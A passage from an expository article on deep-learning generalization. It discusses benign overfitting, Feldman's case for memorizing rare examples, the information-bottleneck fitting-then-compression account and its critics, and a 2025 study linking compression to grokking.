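Deep networks do not always overfit so harmlessly. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) places many practical cases between harmful and benign, though much closer to benign. It describes the question of when overfitting is benign as unsolved beyond least-squares problems. Kubo and colleagues call the overfitting in their seven-layer network benign because its test loss improved while it still fitted the wrong labels. Comparing it with the same network trained only on correct labels would show how much harm the wrong labels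 still did.

### When memorizing helps

Memorization can also improve test accuracy. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that the best possible learner may have to memorize if its data contain many rare types. When only one training photo shows an unusual variety of bird, a learner cannot determine whether the photo's label reflects a real type or a mistake. But if it ignores the label, it cannot recognize the next bird of that variety.

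Suppose 10% of all photographs belong to 5,000 rare types, each accounting for one photograph in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 photographs, about 1,840 of these types appear exactly once, and together they make up 3.7% of new photographs. A network that does not learn from single examples can only guess the labels of these new photographs, so it may lose several percentage points of accuracy. A network that memorizes single examples will probably memorize some wrong labels too, but this reduces accuracy only slightly if each wrong label affects only very similar photographs.

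A network may well need high-order interactions to recognize a rare type, just as it does for a mislabelled image. The group's mislabelled-image test therefore cannot distinguish harmful from useful memorization. Matching with a baseline network is also unreliable. If the baseline trains on 10,000 test photographs, there is only an 18% chance that they include any given rare type from the example, so the method would count most of these useful interactions as non-generalizable.

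Ren and colleagues suggest dropping training examples whose high-order interactions rise, but this could remove the photographs that teach a network about rare types. Researchers could check this by training one network with a known set of rare examples and another without them, then testing both on new photographs of the same types. If the first network is more accurate on these photographs and relies on extra high-order interactions for them, learning complex interactions late in training has helped it generalize.

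### Fitting first, then compression

A well-known account based on information bottleneck theory also divides training into two phases, but complexity changes in the opposite order. In this theory, a good internal representation keeps the information about an input that helps predict its label and discards the rest. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For a layer's activity T, an input X and a label Y, the aim is to keep I(T; Y) high and I(T; X) low.

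Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in 2017 that networks train in two phases, fitting and then compression. During fitting, a layer gains information about both the inputs and the labels. During compression, which takes longer, it loses information about the inputs but keeps its information about the labels. They argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalize.

Andrew Saxe and others disputed this in 2018. They found compression mainly in networks whose activation function levels off at both ends, such as tanh. Networks with ReLUs generally did not compress, yet could generalize just as well. The measurement method can also create apparent compression, because researchers usually sort a neuron's activity into bins before they calculate mutual information. If the activity for different inputs is spread evenly over eight bins, the measured information is 3 bits.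 If the weights then grow and push all activity towards the two ends of the range, only two bins remain in use and the measured information falls to 1 bit, even though the exact activity may still distinguish every input.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) revived the idea in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics* and linked it to double descent and grokking, the delayed generalization seen in arithmetic tasks. They trained small transformers for a million steps on two tasks, modular division and composing permutations of five objects. (The paper gives the modulus as 96, but division by every nonzero number works only with a prime modulus, such as the 97 in the original grokking study.) They compared when test accuracy improved, when test loss began its second fall and when the measured information about the inputs began to decline.

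| | Division | Rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Second fall and compression begin | about 5,000 steps | about 100,000 steps |
| Compression ends | about 100,000 steps | between 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps |

The three changes roughly coincided in both tasks and in a separate test with weight decay. De Mello Koch and Ghosh propose that all three reflect a slow phase in which the network discards irrelevant detail. They consider this plausible but say their results do not establish it. Both tasks are artificial, and the comparison relies on plots with a logarithmic time axis, on which large differences in timing can look small. De Mello Koch and Ghosh also sort each neuron's activity into bins, so Saxe's objection may apply.

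The two accounts can describe the same training run if it lasts long enough. De Mello Koch and Ghosh's fitting phase continues until the training error reaches zero, so it could include both the removal and the growth phase. Complexity would fall as the network loses its random interactions, rise as it fits the training data, and fall again during compression as it finds a simpler solution. The group's papers would have described only the first two changes.

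Compression and low interaction order are different, however. Suppose an input consists of ten random bits. A layer that copies all ten carries 10 bits of information about the input, but every interaction has order 1. A layer that keeps only their parity carries 1 bit and contains interactions up to order 10. If a task depends on parity, a network may have to raise its interaction order to compress.

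De Mello Koch and Ghosh also discuss a measure more closely related to interactions, the number of linear regions. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each. According to the grokking studies they review, the number of regions keeps falling after the training loss has levelled off, and the regions move away from the training examples. If an image and all its masked versions lay in the same region, every interaction in the network's raw class scores would have order 1. Fewer regions should therefore mean fewer high-order interactions, at least if masking does not move the image too far. Researchers could count the regions that an image crosses as they mask its patches and check whether this count falls with the average interaction order during the second improvement.
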